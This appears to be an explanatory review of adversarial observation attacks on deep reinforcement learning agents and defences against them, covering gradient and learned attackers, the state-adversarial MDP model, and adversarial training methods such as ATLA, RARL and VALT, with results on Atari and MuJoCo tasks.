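# Defending deep reinforcement learning agents against adversarial inputs: adversarial training, input prediction and the shortage of countermeasures

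## How deep reinforcement learning agents are attacked through their inputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many repetitions the agent learns to choose actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, so it can work directly from screen pixels, camera images or a long list of joint angles. These agents have outplayed people at Atari games and Go, and researchers have trained them to handle objects, walk in simulation and drive.

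A change to an image that no person would notice can make a neural network mislabel it. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and deep reinforcement learning agents are vulnerable to them too. An attacker who can slightly alter an agent's sensor readings, but not its program or environment, can often make the agent lose a game it had mastered or make a simulated robot walk the wrong way. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2017 and began testing defences the same year.

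### Policies, returns and action values

The standard description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

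A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

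Two learning algorithms are common in this field. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate $Q$ for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy network and limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Researchers mostly use DQN for Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of joystick moves. They usually use PPO for simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, such as the one-legged Hopper or the four-legged Ant, where actions are continuous.

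### The observation attack and its budget

An observation attack changes what the agent receives and leaves the true state of the environment alone. Altered pixels in Pong do not move the ball, and a false GPS reading does not move the car. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey, separate such attacks from those that alter the dynamics of the environment. They also point out that a changed observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. All the damage has to pass through a wrong action. (An opponent in a shared game who beats the agent through odd behaviour is a different threat, because that opponent really does change the state.)

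Attacks are usually limited by an attack budget $\epsilon$, the most the attacker may change each component of the observation. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could blank the screen. If the true state is $s$, the attacker may show the agent any $\hat{s}$ with $|\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon$ for every component $i$. These allowed states form an $L_\infty$ ball around $s$. A typical budget for Atari games is 1/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is one step of brightness in an 8-bit image. Typical budgets for the MuJoCo robots run from 0.05 to 0.15 on rescaled inputs.

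The $L_\infty$ ball is a convenient but rather crude limit on an attack, because it allows the same error in every input. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant error to one input at a time of a PPO agent controlling Hopper, whose clean return was about 3,548. An error of 0.2 in the torso's height cut the return to 2,169, while the same error in its angle had no measurable effect. An error of 0.4 in the angle still left the return at 3,584, but the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. Sensitivity also varies from moment to moment, since a robot about to fall tolerates less error than one standing firmly. The budget $\epsilon$ therefore does not measure how severe an attack is, and an agent that withstands $\epsilon = 0.15$ on one robot is not necessarily more robust than one that fails at 0.05 on another.

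The attacker's knowledge matters as much as its budget. A white-box attacker, unlike a black-box attacker, has the agent's network and can compute with it. Researchers normally let both kinds of attacker know the true state, which the agent under attack does not know. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also gives its strongest attackers the agent's learned action values.

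### From one gradient step to a trained attacker

An example with invented numbers shows how a tiny change to the input can flip a decision. Suppose a driving agent approaches a fork and must go left or right. Its input is an image of 1,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. For the true image, its network correctly gives $Q(\text{left}) = 10$ and $Q(\text{right}) = 6$, so the agent goes left.

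Close to this image, the network behaves almost linearly. Raising a pixel by a small amount moves the estimate for left by 0.25 times that amount, up for some pixels and down for others, and moves the estimate for right by the same amount in the opposite direction. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 changes every pixel by that much, in whichever direction lowers the estimate for left and raises the estimate for right. Each pixel shifts each estimate by only 0.0025, but a thousand pixels shift it by 2.5. The network then gives 7.5 for left and 8.5 for right, so the agent turns right. The car and the fork have not moved and going right is still worth 6, so the agent gets 4 less than it would have by turning left.

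Random noise of the same size would almost certainly have failed. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the gap of 4 between the two actions typically shifts by about 0.16. The attack works because all of its pixel changes shift the gap in the same direction, so their effects add up.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this for a real network. The attacker computes the gradient of a loss $J$ with respect to the input, keeps only its sign, and takes one step of full size:

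$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method from image classification to reinforcement learning agents. Their loss treats the agent's currently preferred action as the correct label, so raising the loss pushes the agent away from that action. They attacked agents for four Atari games, trained with DQN and with two algorithms that learn a policy directly. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the image is stored in 8-bit form. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. Changes computed on one network also lowered the scores of other networks trained for the same game, even with a different algorithm, though by less. An attacker who can train a substitute network therefore doesn't need access to the victim's.

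In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared FGSM with random noise on an agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the agent, while FGSM changes of 0.001 were enough to attack it successfully. They also tried retraining the agent on perturbed frames, an early version of what became adversarial training.

Since a network is only roughly linear, one large step can miss the most harmful input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ran ten such steps on every frame against undefended DQN agents, with a budget of 1/255. Scores fell from 21 to −21 in Pong (the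 best and worst possible), from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

Gradient attacks of this sort alter an observation to make the agent's current action wrong or poor, but do not plan for the whole episode. A learned attacker plans ahead because it is a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to lower one fixed agent's return over the episode. It receives the true state and outputs a change within the budget, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Training it requires running the agent many times, but not access to the agent's gradients.

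Attacks can differ greatly in strength. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested an undefended PPO agent on Ant whose clean return was 5,687. Random noise lowered the return only to 5,261. Robust Sarsa, the strongest of the earlier attacks, learns the agent's action values and then follows their gradient, and it lowered the return to 268. The paper's learned attacker lowered it to −872. A robot that stops moving gets a return near zero, so a return this far below zero means that the attack made it move away from its goal.

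A static attacker does not know that a defence is in place, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. A defence that stops a static attacker may therefore still fail against an adaptive one. Both attackers can use the same method. If a designer puts a filter in front of the network to clean up observations, PGD computed on the bare network is a static attack, and PGD computed through both the filter and the network is an adaptive one. Some of the attackers that Venkatesh and colleagues trained go further and observe the agent's internal record of which states it might be in.

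### Why the losses add up

An agent's wrong action determines which state comes next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture. In the driving example, the loss of 4 already includes the consequences of being on the worse road, but it assumes that nobody interferes after the turn. If the attack continues, the agent loses more on that road.

A standard identity, which Chen and colleagues use to size their perturbation sets, makes the sum exact. Write $J(\pi)$ for the clean return, $J(\pi_\nu)$ for the return under attacker $\nu$, and $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ for the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. Then

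$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-A^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions of the attacked agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front is 100. An attacker who costs the agent only 0.1 per step on average removes 10 from the return, as much as the left turn was worth in total. The states in that average are also the ones into which the attack has steered the agent. It may have met few of them in training, and its network may be least reliable there.

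Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning into an upper limit on the damage in 2020. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, later found a mistake in the constant and corrected it. In their version the loss under the best attack is at most

$$\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the average total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the attack. (Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions can assign to the same event.) At $\gamma = 0.99$ the correction changes the constant by only one percent, from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward. Either figure is enormous. Two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so the limit carries information only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than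 one percentage point on average. It is a good reason to want an agent whose actions stay put under small changes of input, and a poor guarantee for an agent whose actions move noticeably.

Because the agent acts over time, an attacker can also choose when to strike, which is not possible in classification. Kos and Song injected FGSM changes only in frames where the agent's own value estimate was high, which in Pong tends to mean that the agent is about to score. This took about 120 injections per episode and was far more effective than attacking every tenth frame, which took about 125.

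### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

In their 2020 paper Zhang and colleagues gave the problem the formal model that most later work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process or SA-MDP. It is an MDP with one extra element, $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$, where $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. With the usual budget, $B(s)$ is the $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. Each step runs as follows:

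- The environment is in state $s$, and the attacker picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
- The agent draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$.
- The environment pays the reward and moves to the next state according to $p(\cdot|s,a)$, starting from the true state $s$.

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) resembles a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the textbook model of an agent with noisy sensors. The noise in a POMDP follows fixed probabilities, whereas the attacker in an SA-MDP chooses the error after studying the policy.

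Suppose first that the agent is fixed. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP of its own. Its states are the true states, its "actions" are the observations it can show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent has become part of the attacker's environment, because showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)$. The agent's value under the best attack satisfies

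$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\,\right]$$

where the average runs over the action that the agent draws on receiving $\hat{s}$, and over the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ to which that action leads from the true state $s$. This is the familiar equation for an optimal policy with a minimum over observations where the maximum over actions would be. A best attacker therefore exists under the same mild conditions as an optimal policy in an MDP, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for it, which is the theory behind the learned attacker. With neural networks the search only approximates the optimum, and so an attacked return measured in an experiment may be higher than the true worst case.

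The agent's side of the problem is harder. In an ordinary MDP there is always one policy that is best from every state at once, and it can be deterministic and memoryless. Zhang and colleagues showed that in an SA-MDP this can fail, with an example of three states arranged in a circle. The agent can stay where it is or move on to the next state. In S1 moving pays 1, and in S2 and S3 staying pays 1. The attacker may show any of the three states at any time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the values are:

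| Policy | Clean value from S1, S2, S3 | Value under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing with one, because the attacker shows the agent S2 when the state is S1, and S1 otherwise. A policy that chooses actions by coin toss is immune, since it ignores what the agent observes. To be best from every state, a policy would have to earn 100 from S2. The attacker can show S1 at every step regardless of the true state, so such a policy must stay put even when it observes S1. It then earns 0 from S1, where the coin-toss policy earns 50, so no policy is best from all three starting states.

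Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent with memory could escape this. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same example to prove that it cannot. If the attacker always shows S1, agents that started in S1 and S2 remember identical histories, provided they do not see their rewards while acting. However, a best policy does exist for a given distribution of starting states, at least with finitely many states and actions, and there memory can help a great deal. An agent that knows it starts in S1 can move once, then always stay, and collect the full 100 whatever the attacker shows, which no memoryless policy can match. Kaplowitz and colleagues also give an algorithm that approximates such policies, but so far it handles only small games and short horizons, the largest being a twelve-step lookahead in Freeway.

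These difficulties arise even without neural networks. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a grid of cells containing a goal and some traps, where the agent's policy was a lookup table computed exactly. An attacker who could only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one kept the agent from the goal and repeatedly sent it into a trap. When they held that attacker fixed, the task became a POMDP, and a controller with only eight memory states recovered an almost perfect score. An agent can therefore fail because its network is too sensitive to its input, or because its policy, even if computed exactly, relies on observations being true.

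Defences fall into three families. Adversarial training gathers the agent's experience while an attacker perturbs its observations, with the aim of producing a policy that has already learned to cope with such attacks. Robustness regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a small change of input could change the agent's output or lower its value. It is meant to keep the agent stable under every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, and in some cases it comes with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the action will not change. Prediction-based defences use past observations or a learned model of normal inputs to estimate what the agent should be receiving, then use that estimate to check or replace the actual observation. An early example is the visual foresight method of *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*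 (2017). The aim is for the agent to notice an attack and keep acting sensibly during it.

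## Adversarial training: practising against an attacker

An agent trained in a clean environment receives only true observations, so its training does not favour actions that would still work if an observation were false. Adversarial training fills this gap by attacking the agent as it learns, so that it earns reward only by acting well on altered observations.

The main argument for this approach is that an attack can change which plan is best. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a deep valley by one of two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short bridge is worth 10 to an agent with true observations and 0 to an agent under attack,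 which falls off. The wide bridge is worth 7 without an attack and 6 with one. An agent trained on clean data chooses the short bridge. Making its network less sensitive to its input may help it stay on that bridge, but won't make it choose the wide one, because 10 and 7 are the correct values in a clean environment. An agent that has practised under attack has learned from the outcomes worth 0 and 6, so it takes the wide bridge.

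Attacks also steer an agent into states that it seldom visits on its own, so an agent that trains under attack learns what to do there. Random noise would work less well, because its effects mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker looks for the agent's weak points. Adversarial training requires no mathematical analysis of the network, and it works with the learning algorithms that researchers already use.

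### The max-min objective and the training loop

In the notation of the state-adversarial Markov decision process, adversarial training looks for the policy weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

The inner minimum is a policy's return under the attacker that lowers it most, and the outer maximum is the highest such return over all policies. In the valley, the minimum is 0 for the short bridge and 6 for the wide one, so the maximum is 6. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) states the objective for a given initial state, which avoids the problem that one policy might not be best from every starting state.

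With neural networks nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly, so training alternates between the two sides. In the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent and the attacker, both neural networks, start with random weights.
2. The attacker's weights stay fixed while the agent plays. At each step the attacker receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change, the program trims the result to fit the attack budget, and the agent acts on the altered observation $\hat{s}$.
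3. PPO uses the record of altered observations, actions and rewards to update the agent so that its return rises.
4. The agent's weights stay fixed and the two play again. This time the program records the true states, the attacker's changes and the rewards with their sign reversed.
5. PPO uses this second record to update the attacker so that the agent's return falls.
6. The loop goes back to step 2.

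The true state is always available in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues found that letting the agent learn from it during training made the agent worse. The agent will later have to act on altered observations, so it must learn their value.

The methods below differ mainly in the attacker they use. A gradient attacker such as FGSM does not need steps 4 and 5, because it computes its change to the input from the agent's current network at every frame. It therefore takes little computation and is always up to date, which is presumably why the first experiments used it.

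### Practice against gradient attacks

In 2017 Kos and Song trained an agent on clean Pong until it played perfectly. They then retrained it with random noise or FGSM changes in every frame, froze it, and attacked it again. The retrained agents withstood FGSM, even when the changes were larger or smaller than those used in retraining. Retraining on random noise also helped if the noise was sufficiently strong. Kos and Song called these results preliminary. They also took a single frame, altered it step by step in two directions, and plotted which action the agent chose at each point. The plot was divided into patches of different actions before retraining, and it looked even more fragmented afterwards. At least around that frame, the agent had learned to cope with FGSM without becoming less sensitive to small changes in general. Kos and Song warned that slower attacks, which search for the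 best change by optimisation, might still succeed.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, varied how often they attacked agents during training. They continued training DQN agents that had nearly finished learning Breakout or Pong, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004 to alter each observation with a fixed probability. At probabilities of 20% and 40%, the scores fell to a low point and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, the agents had not recovered by the end of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir attribute the turning point to the DQN's replay memory, a store of past experience from which the algorithm draws random samples. The agent can adapt only once the store holds enough attacked frames for them to appear in those samples. The agents that recovered played almost as well as the original agents on clean frames, and better than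 them when FGSM altered every frame.

In both experiments, the agents faced the same type of attack in testing as in training. Zhang and colleagues later ran a harder test of a method that Pattanaik and colleagues had proposed in 2017. In this method, the attacker uses the agent's action values to push it towards the action it rates worst, rather than just away from the best one, and the agent trains on the resulting observations. Zhang and colleagues retrained such agents on four simulated robots and recorded the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including their own learned attacker. The method raised the lowest return from −660 to 447 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and from −872 to −672 on Ant. The trained agents did worse than undefended ones on Hopper (291 against 636) and on Walker2d, a walking pair of legs (733 against 1,086).

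The attack was too weak to train agents well. It reduced the returns of undefended agents less than random noise of the same size did, to 5,761 on HalfCheetah and 3,424 on Walker2d, compared with 5,486 and 3,007 under noise. Pattanaik and colleagues had designed their method mainly for robustness to changes in the environment, such as mass and friction, and not for this test. Zhang and colleagues give a different reason why training on attacked frames had not been very successful for Atari games, which is that the weakness lies mostly in how the network processes the image. They consider it more effective to constrain the network directly.

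Wang kept the gradient attacker but derived it from the max-min objective. At each state the most harmful observation is the one that minimises the expected action value,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat{s})\, Q(s,a)$$

An attacker who has only the policy doesn't know $Q$. But if the policy is optimal and still slightly random, Wang argues, the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\mu}$ for some positive number $\mu$. The logarithm of the probability is then the action value divided by $\mu$, plus a constant. An attacker can therefore find the most harmful observation by maximising

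$$-\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat{s}) \log \pi(a\,|\,s)$$

which is the cross-entropy between the attacked and the clean policy and needs no action values at all. Early in training the policy is far from optimal and the relation doesn't hold, and Wang simply expects it to become more accurate as learning goes on.

Wang trained PPO agents on the Atari games Boxing, SpaceInvaders and Carnival, computing the attack with seven steps of PGD. The agents acted on attacked observations throughout training, whereas Kos and Song introduced the attack only after clean training. Standard PPO agents almost stopped scoring under attack, while the adversarially trained agents were more robust than those from earlier defences across a range of attacks. The advantage depended on the game. In Boxing, staged retraining like Kos and Song's also produced a robust agent, while in SpaceInvaders Wang's own attack still cut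 the returns of adversarially trained agents significantly. All the attacks in this comparison work one state at a time and don't plan over an episode, so the agents trained against only a rough approximation of the inner minimum.

### A trained opponent that pushes

An attacker that plans has to learn. The first influential method with such an attacker was *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), in which a second network pushes the robot instead of altering its observations. The aim was to prepare policies trained in simulation for the real world, where masses and friction differ from the simulator's. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that such differences act on the robot like an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, adds a force at the point of contact against the direction of motion. An agent that can withstand an opponent's pushes should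 therefore also cope with the simulator's errors.

The opponent acts on the foot of Hopper, both feet of Walker2d, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the two networks train in turns as in the loop above. A task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright shows what the opponent gains by planning. When the cart is moving fast with the pole vertical, the trained opponent pushes in the direction of motion. The cart must then speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and may run out of track. The agent could counter the more obvious push, against the motion, by simply slowing down.

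Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task from different random starting points, with and without the opponent. Without any disturbance, the best HalfCheetah agent trained with RARL scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary agent. For Walker2d, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. For Hopper and a swimming robot, the best agents from the two methods scored about the same. The RARL agents also did better when the torso was heavier or lighter than in training, when friction changed, and when a new opponent was trained against the finished agent.

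This is only indirect evidence about observation attacks, because a RARL agent always receives the true state. With a fixed opponent, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process with unusual physics, whereas an agent facing a fixed observation attacker has the harder problem of acting without knowing the true state. RARL's lasting contribution is its training loop, which later defences against observation attacks adopted, along with its difficulties.

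One difficulty is balancing the two sides. Pinto and colleagues found that an agent trained against a fixed opponent could overfit to that opponent's particular pushes, and they warned that very large forces make learning unstable. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the opponent in RARL can also learn faster than the agent and then push too hard for the agent to learn anything. The paper proposes scoring the contest by the agent's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. A larger push then benefits the opponent only if it does proportionately more harm.

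A single opponent also represents only one way of attacking. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains the agent against a group of opponents and, in each round, updates only those that currently hurt it most. Agents trained with single-opponent RARL coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but agents trained with the group method did better against newly trained opponents. Agents trained by updating the whole group in every round performed poorly even against the worst opponent in their own group.

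### Alternating training with a learned observation attacker

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues extended the learned attacker to observations and named the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It uses the loop described above, with PPO training both the agent and the attacker. They also tried ATLA with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step, because an agent that cannot trust its current observation may be able to work out the true state from earlier ones. A further version added the penalty used in robustness regularisation.

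They tested on four MuJoCo robots, with budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. Results in this field vary widely between training runs, so they trained 21 agents per method, attacked each one, and reported the agent with median robustness. Each cell below gives the clean return and then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, which together used hundreds of separate attackers.

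| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| Regularisation alone | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
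| ATLA with memory and regularisation | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory helps on every robot when the agent is also trained against an attacker, but it is of little use without that training, since the second row is hardly better than the first. An agent evidently doesn't learn to compare its current observation with earlier ones unless its observations are sometimes false during training.

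On Hopper and Walker2d, ATLA with memory was also more robust than regularisation alone. Zhang and colleagues tried heavier penalties on Hopper, but these did not close the gap, and the heaviest reduced the clean return to 1,436. This is to be expected if part of the agent's weakness lies in its plan rather than its network, as in the example of the two bridges.

Practice on its own looks much less effective in Ant, where ATLA with memory reached 716 and regularisation alone reached 2,511. Most of the 3,765 in the last row therefore seems to come from the regularisation penalty, or from combining it with practice. The attacker must learn how to change each number in the agent's observation, and Ant's observation has 111 numbers, against 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two. An attacker that learns this poorly gives the agent weaker practice.

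### An attacker that picks the action first

Attacking images is harder still, because the attacker must choose a change for every pixel. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, trained ATLA-type attackers against DQN agents on Atari games and found that the attackers did almost no harm. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, the attacked agent still scored 20 out of 21.

They simplified the attacker's task by splitting it in two. The attack can do damage only through the agent's actions, so a network called the director uses the true state to pick the action the agent should be led to take. A second component, the actor, then finds an observation within the budget that brings the agent as close as possible to that action. The actor needs no training because it follows the gradient of the agent's network, much as PGD does. In an Atari game, the director chooses among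 at most 18 actions instead of thousands of pixel changes, and only this choice requires planning. For robots, the director picks a target from a continuous range of actions.

Sun and colleagues proved that, despite this shortcut, the best director produces the best possible attack if the actor solves its part exactly. With the same budget and amount of training, the new attack was far stronger than the older learned attacker on images, cutting the Pong score to −21, the worst possible. On Ant it lowered the return of an undefended agent to −2,580, against −872 for the older attacker. The older attacker remained slightly stronger on HalfCheetah, so the actor's approximation does weaken the attack somewhat. The new attack also requires access to the agent's network, which is an obstacle for an outsider but not for a designer who is training the agent.

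PA-ATLA puts this attacker into the alternating loop. Sun and colleagues compared it with the most robust version of ATLA, which uses memory and regularisation. The table shows both agents' returns under the older learned attacker and the new one.

| Robot | ATLA, older attacker | ATLA, new attacker | PA-ATLA, older attacker | PA-ATLA, new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
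| Walker2d | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

In the table, agents trained against a stronger attacker had a higher worst result on all four robots, and they lost little against the older attacker, which they had not trained with. However, the ATLA agents had looked safe until they faced a better attacker, and on Ant they then lost nearly all of their apparent robustness. As long as a stronger attacker may exist, the measured return can overstate how well an agent would do in the worst case, and there is no way to tell from the training loop by how much.

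### Doing without a separate attacker

Both methods have to train two agents. As Nakanishi and colleagues point out, alternating training roughly doubles the number of steps in the environment, because the agent's practice runs can't be reused to train the attacker. In their experiments ordinary PPO needed 5 million steps on HalfCheetah and ATLA 10 million. (The time this takes on a computer is a separate cost.)

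The same dependence kept adversarial training from using the most sample-efficient learning algorithms. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from experience gathered by the current policy. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store old experience and reuse it many times, so they need far fewer steps. But an attacker learns to defeat one particular agent. If that agent keeps changing, the stored experience shows how an earlier version reacted to false observations, and an attacker that learns from it is always adapting to an outdated agent.

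Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the second learning process by computing the attacker from the agent's own value estimates. They call the method virtual alternative training, or VALT. It rests on the fact that the attacker's gain is exactly the agent's loss. Suppose the agent has learned $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in the true state $s$ while the attack continues. If the attacker shows $\hat{s}$, the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$, and its expected return is

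$$V(s,\hat{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

apart from a term that SAC adds to keep actions varied. The value of showing $\hat{s}$ to the attacker is the same number with a minus sign, so the attacker has nothing left to learn by trial and error. And since $Q$ already covers the rest of the episode under attack, this attacker plans ahead, unlike an ordinary gradient attack.

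The method also softens the attacker. Instead of always showing the worst observation within the budget, it shows each one with probability

$$\nu(\hat{s}\,|\,s) \propto p(\hat{s}\,|\,s)\, e^{-V(s,\hat{s})/\beta}$$

where $p$ is uniform over the budget and $\beta$ sets how strongly the attacker prefers harmful observations. If one observation leaves the agent with a value of 10 and another with 7, then at $\beta = 1$ the attacker shows the second about 20 times as often as the first, and at $\beta = 3$ only about 2.7 times as often. One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, approximates a similar distribution by mixing uniform noise with the worst observation that PGD can find. The agent then improves its policy against this attacker, its value estimates change, and the attacker changes with them.

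On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS kept a return of 4,647 under the worst of eight attacks after 1 million training steps. ATLA, which Nakanishi and colleagues retrained for the comparison, kept 3,504 after 10 million steps. Results on the other tasks were more mixed. On Ant, the better VALT version kept 2,757, less than the 3,196 of PPO with regularisation, though it used 3 million steps instead of 10 million. On Walker2d, it kept 4,981, compared with 5,180 for SAC with regularisation. On Hopper, it kept 3,212, but undefended SAC already kept 2,979, which left little room for improvement.

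Nakanishi and colleagues also built an alternating method with a SAC agent and a separate attacker trained by PPO. This is a more telling comparison because the agent uses the same algorithm as in VALT. The method scored 1,823 on HalfCheetah after 6 million steps, 1,343 on Walker2d and −354 on Ant, all well below VALT, and came close only on Hopper. The researchers suspect that when both sides learn separately, training rarely settles at a point where each is the best response to the other, and that softening the attacker makes such a point easier to find. VALT both softens the attacker and removes the second learner, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributes.

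VALT does not entirely solve the problem of old data either, because its stored experience still comes from earlier policies. Nakanishi and colleagues also had to choose how much of that experience to collect under attack. On Ant, training VALT-SOFT only on attacked observations ruined the agent's performance, apparently because the agent became too pessimistic. An even mix of clean and attacked observations generally worked well.

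### Keeping the task solvable

Several methods have now failed in the same way. Behzadan and Munir's agents did not recover when the attacker struck in most frames, RARL became unstable under large forces, and VALT-SOFT broke down on Ant. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* and propose a remedy. A reinforcement learning agent learns by comparing better outcomes with worse ones. If an attack is so strong that every course of action fails, the agent has nothing to compare, and it stops improving or forgets what it knew.

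Their example is again a narrow bridge. If the agent can take another route at a small loss of reward, strong attacks near the bridge are useful because they teach it to go round. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an attack that always makes the agent fall teaches it nothing, or teaches it not to try crossing. A fixed attack budget can't suit both cases, or even all of a single episode, since an agent on open ground can tolerate errors that would be fatal on the bridge.

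Schott and colleagues therefore limit the harm that the attack does instead of fixing its size. They pick a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In every state, the attack must leave a well-adapted agent able to reach at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

where $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best value under the strongest attack allowed. At $\alpha = 1$ the attack may do no harm, and at $\alpha = 0$ it may do its worst.

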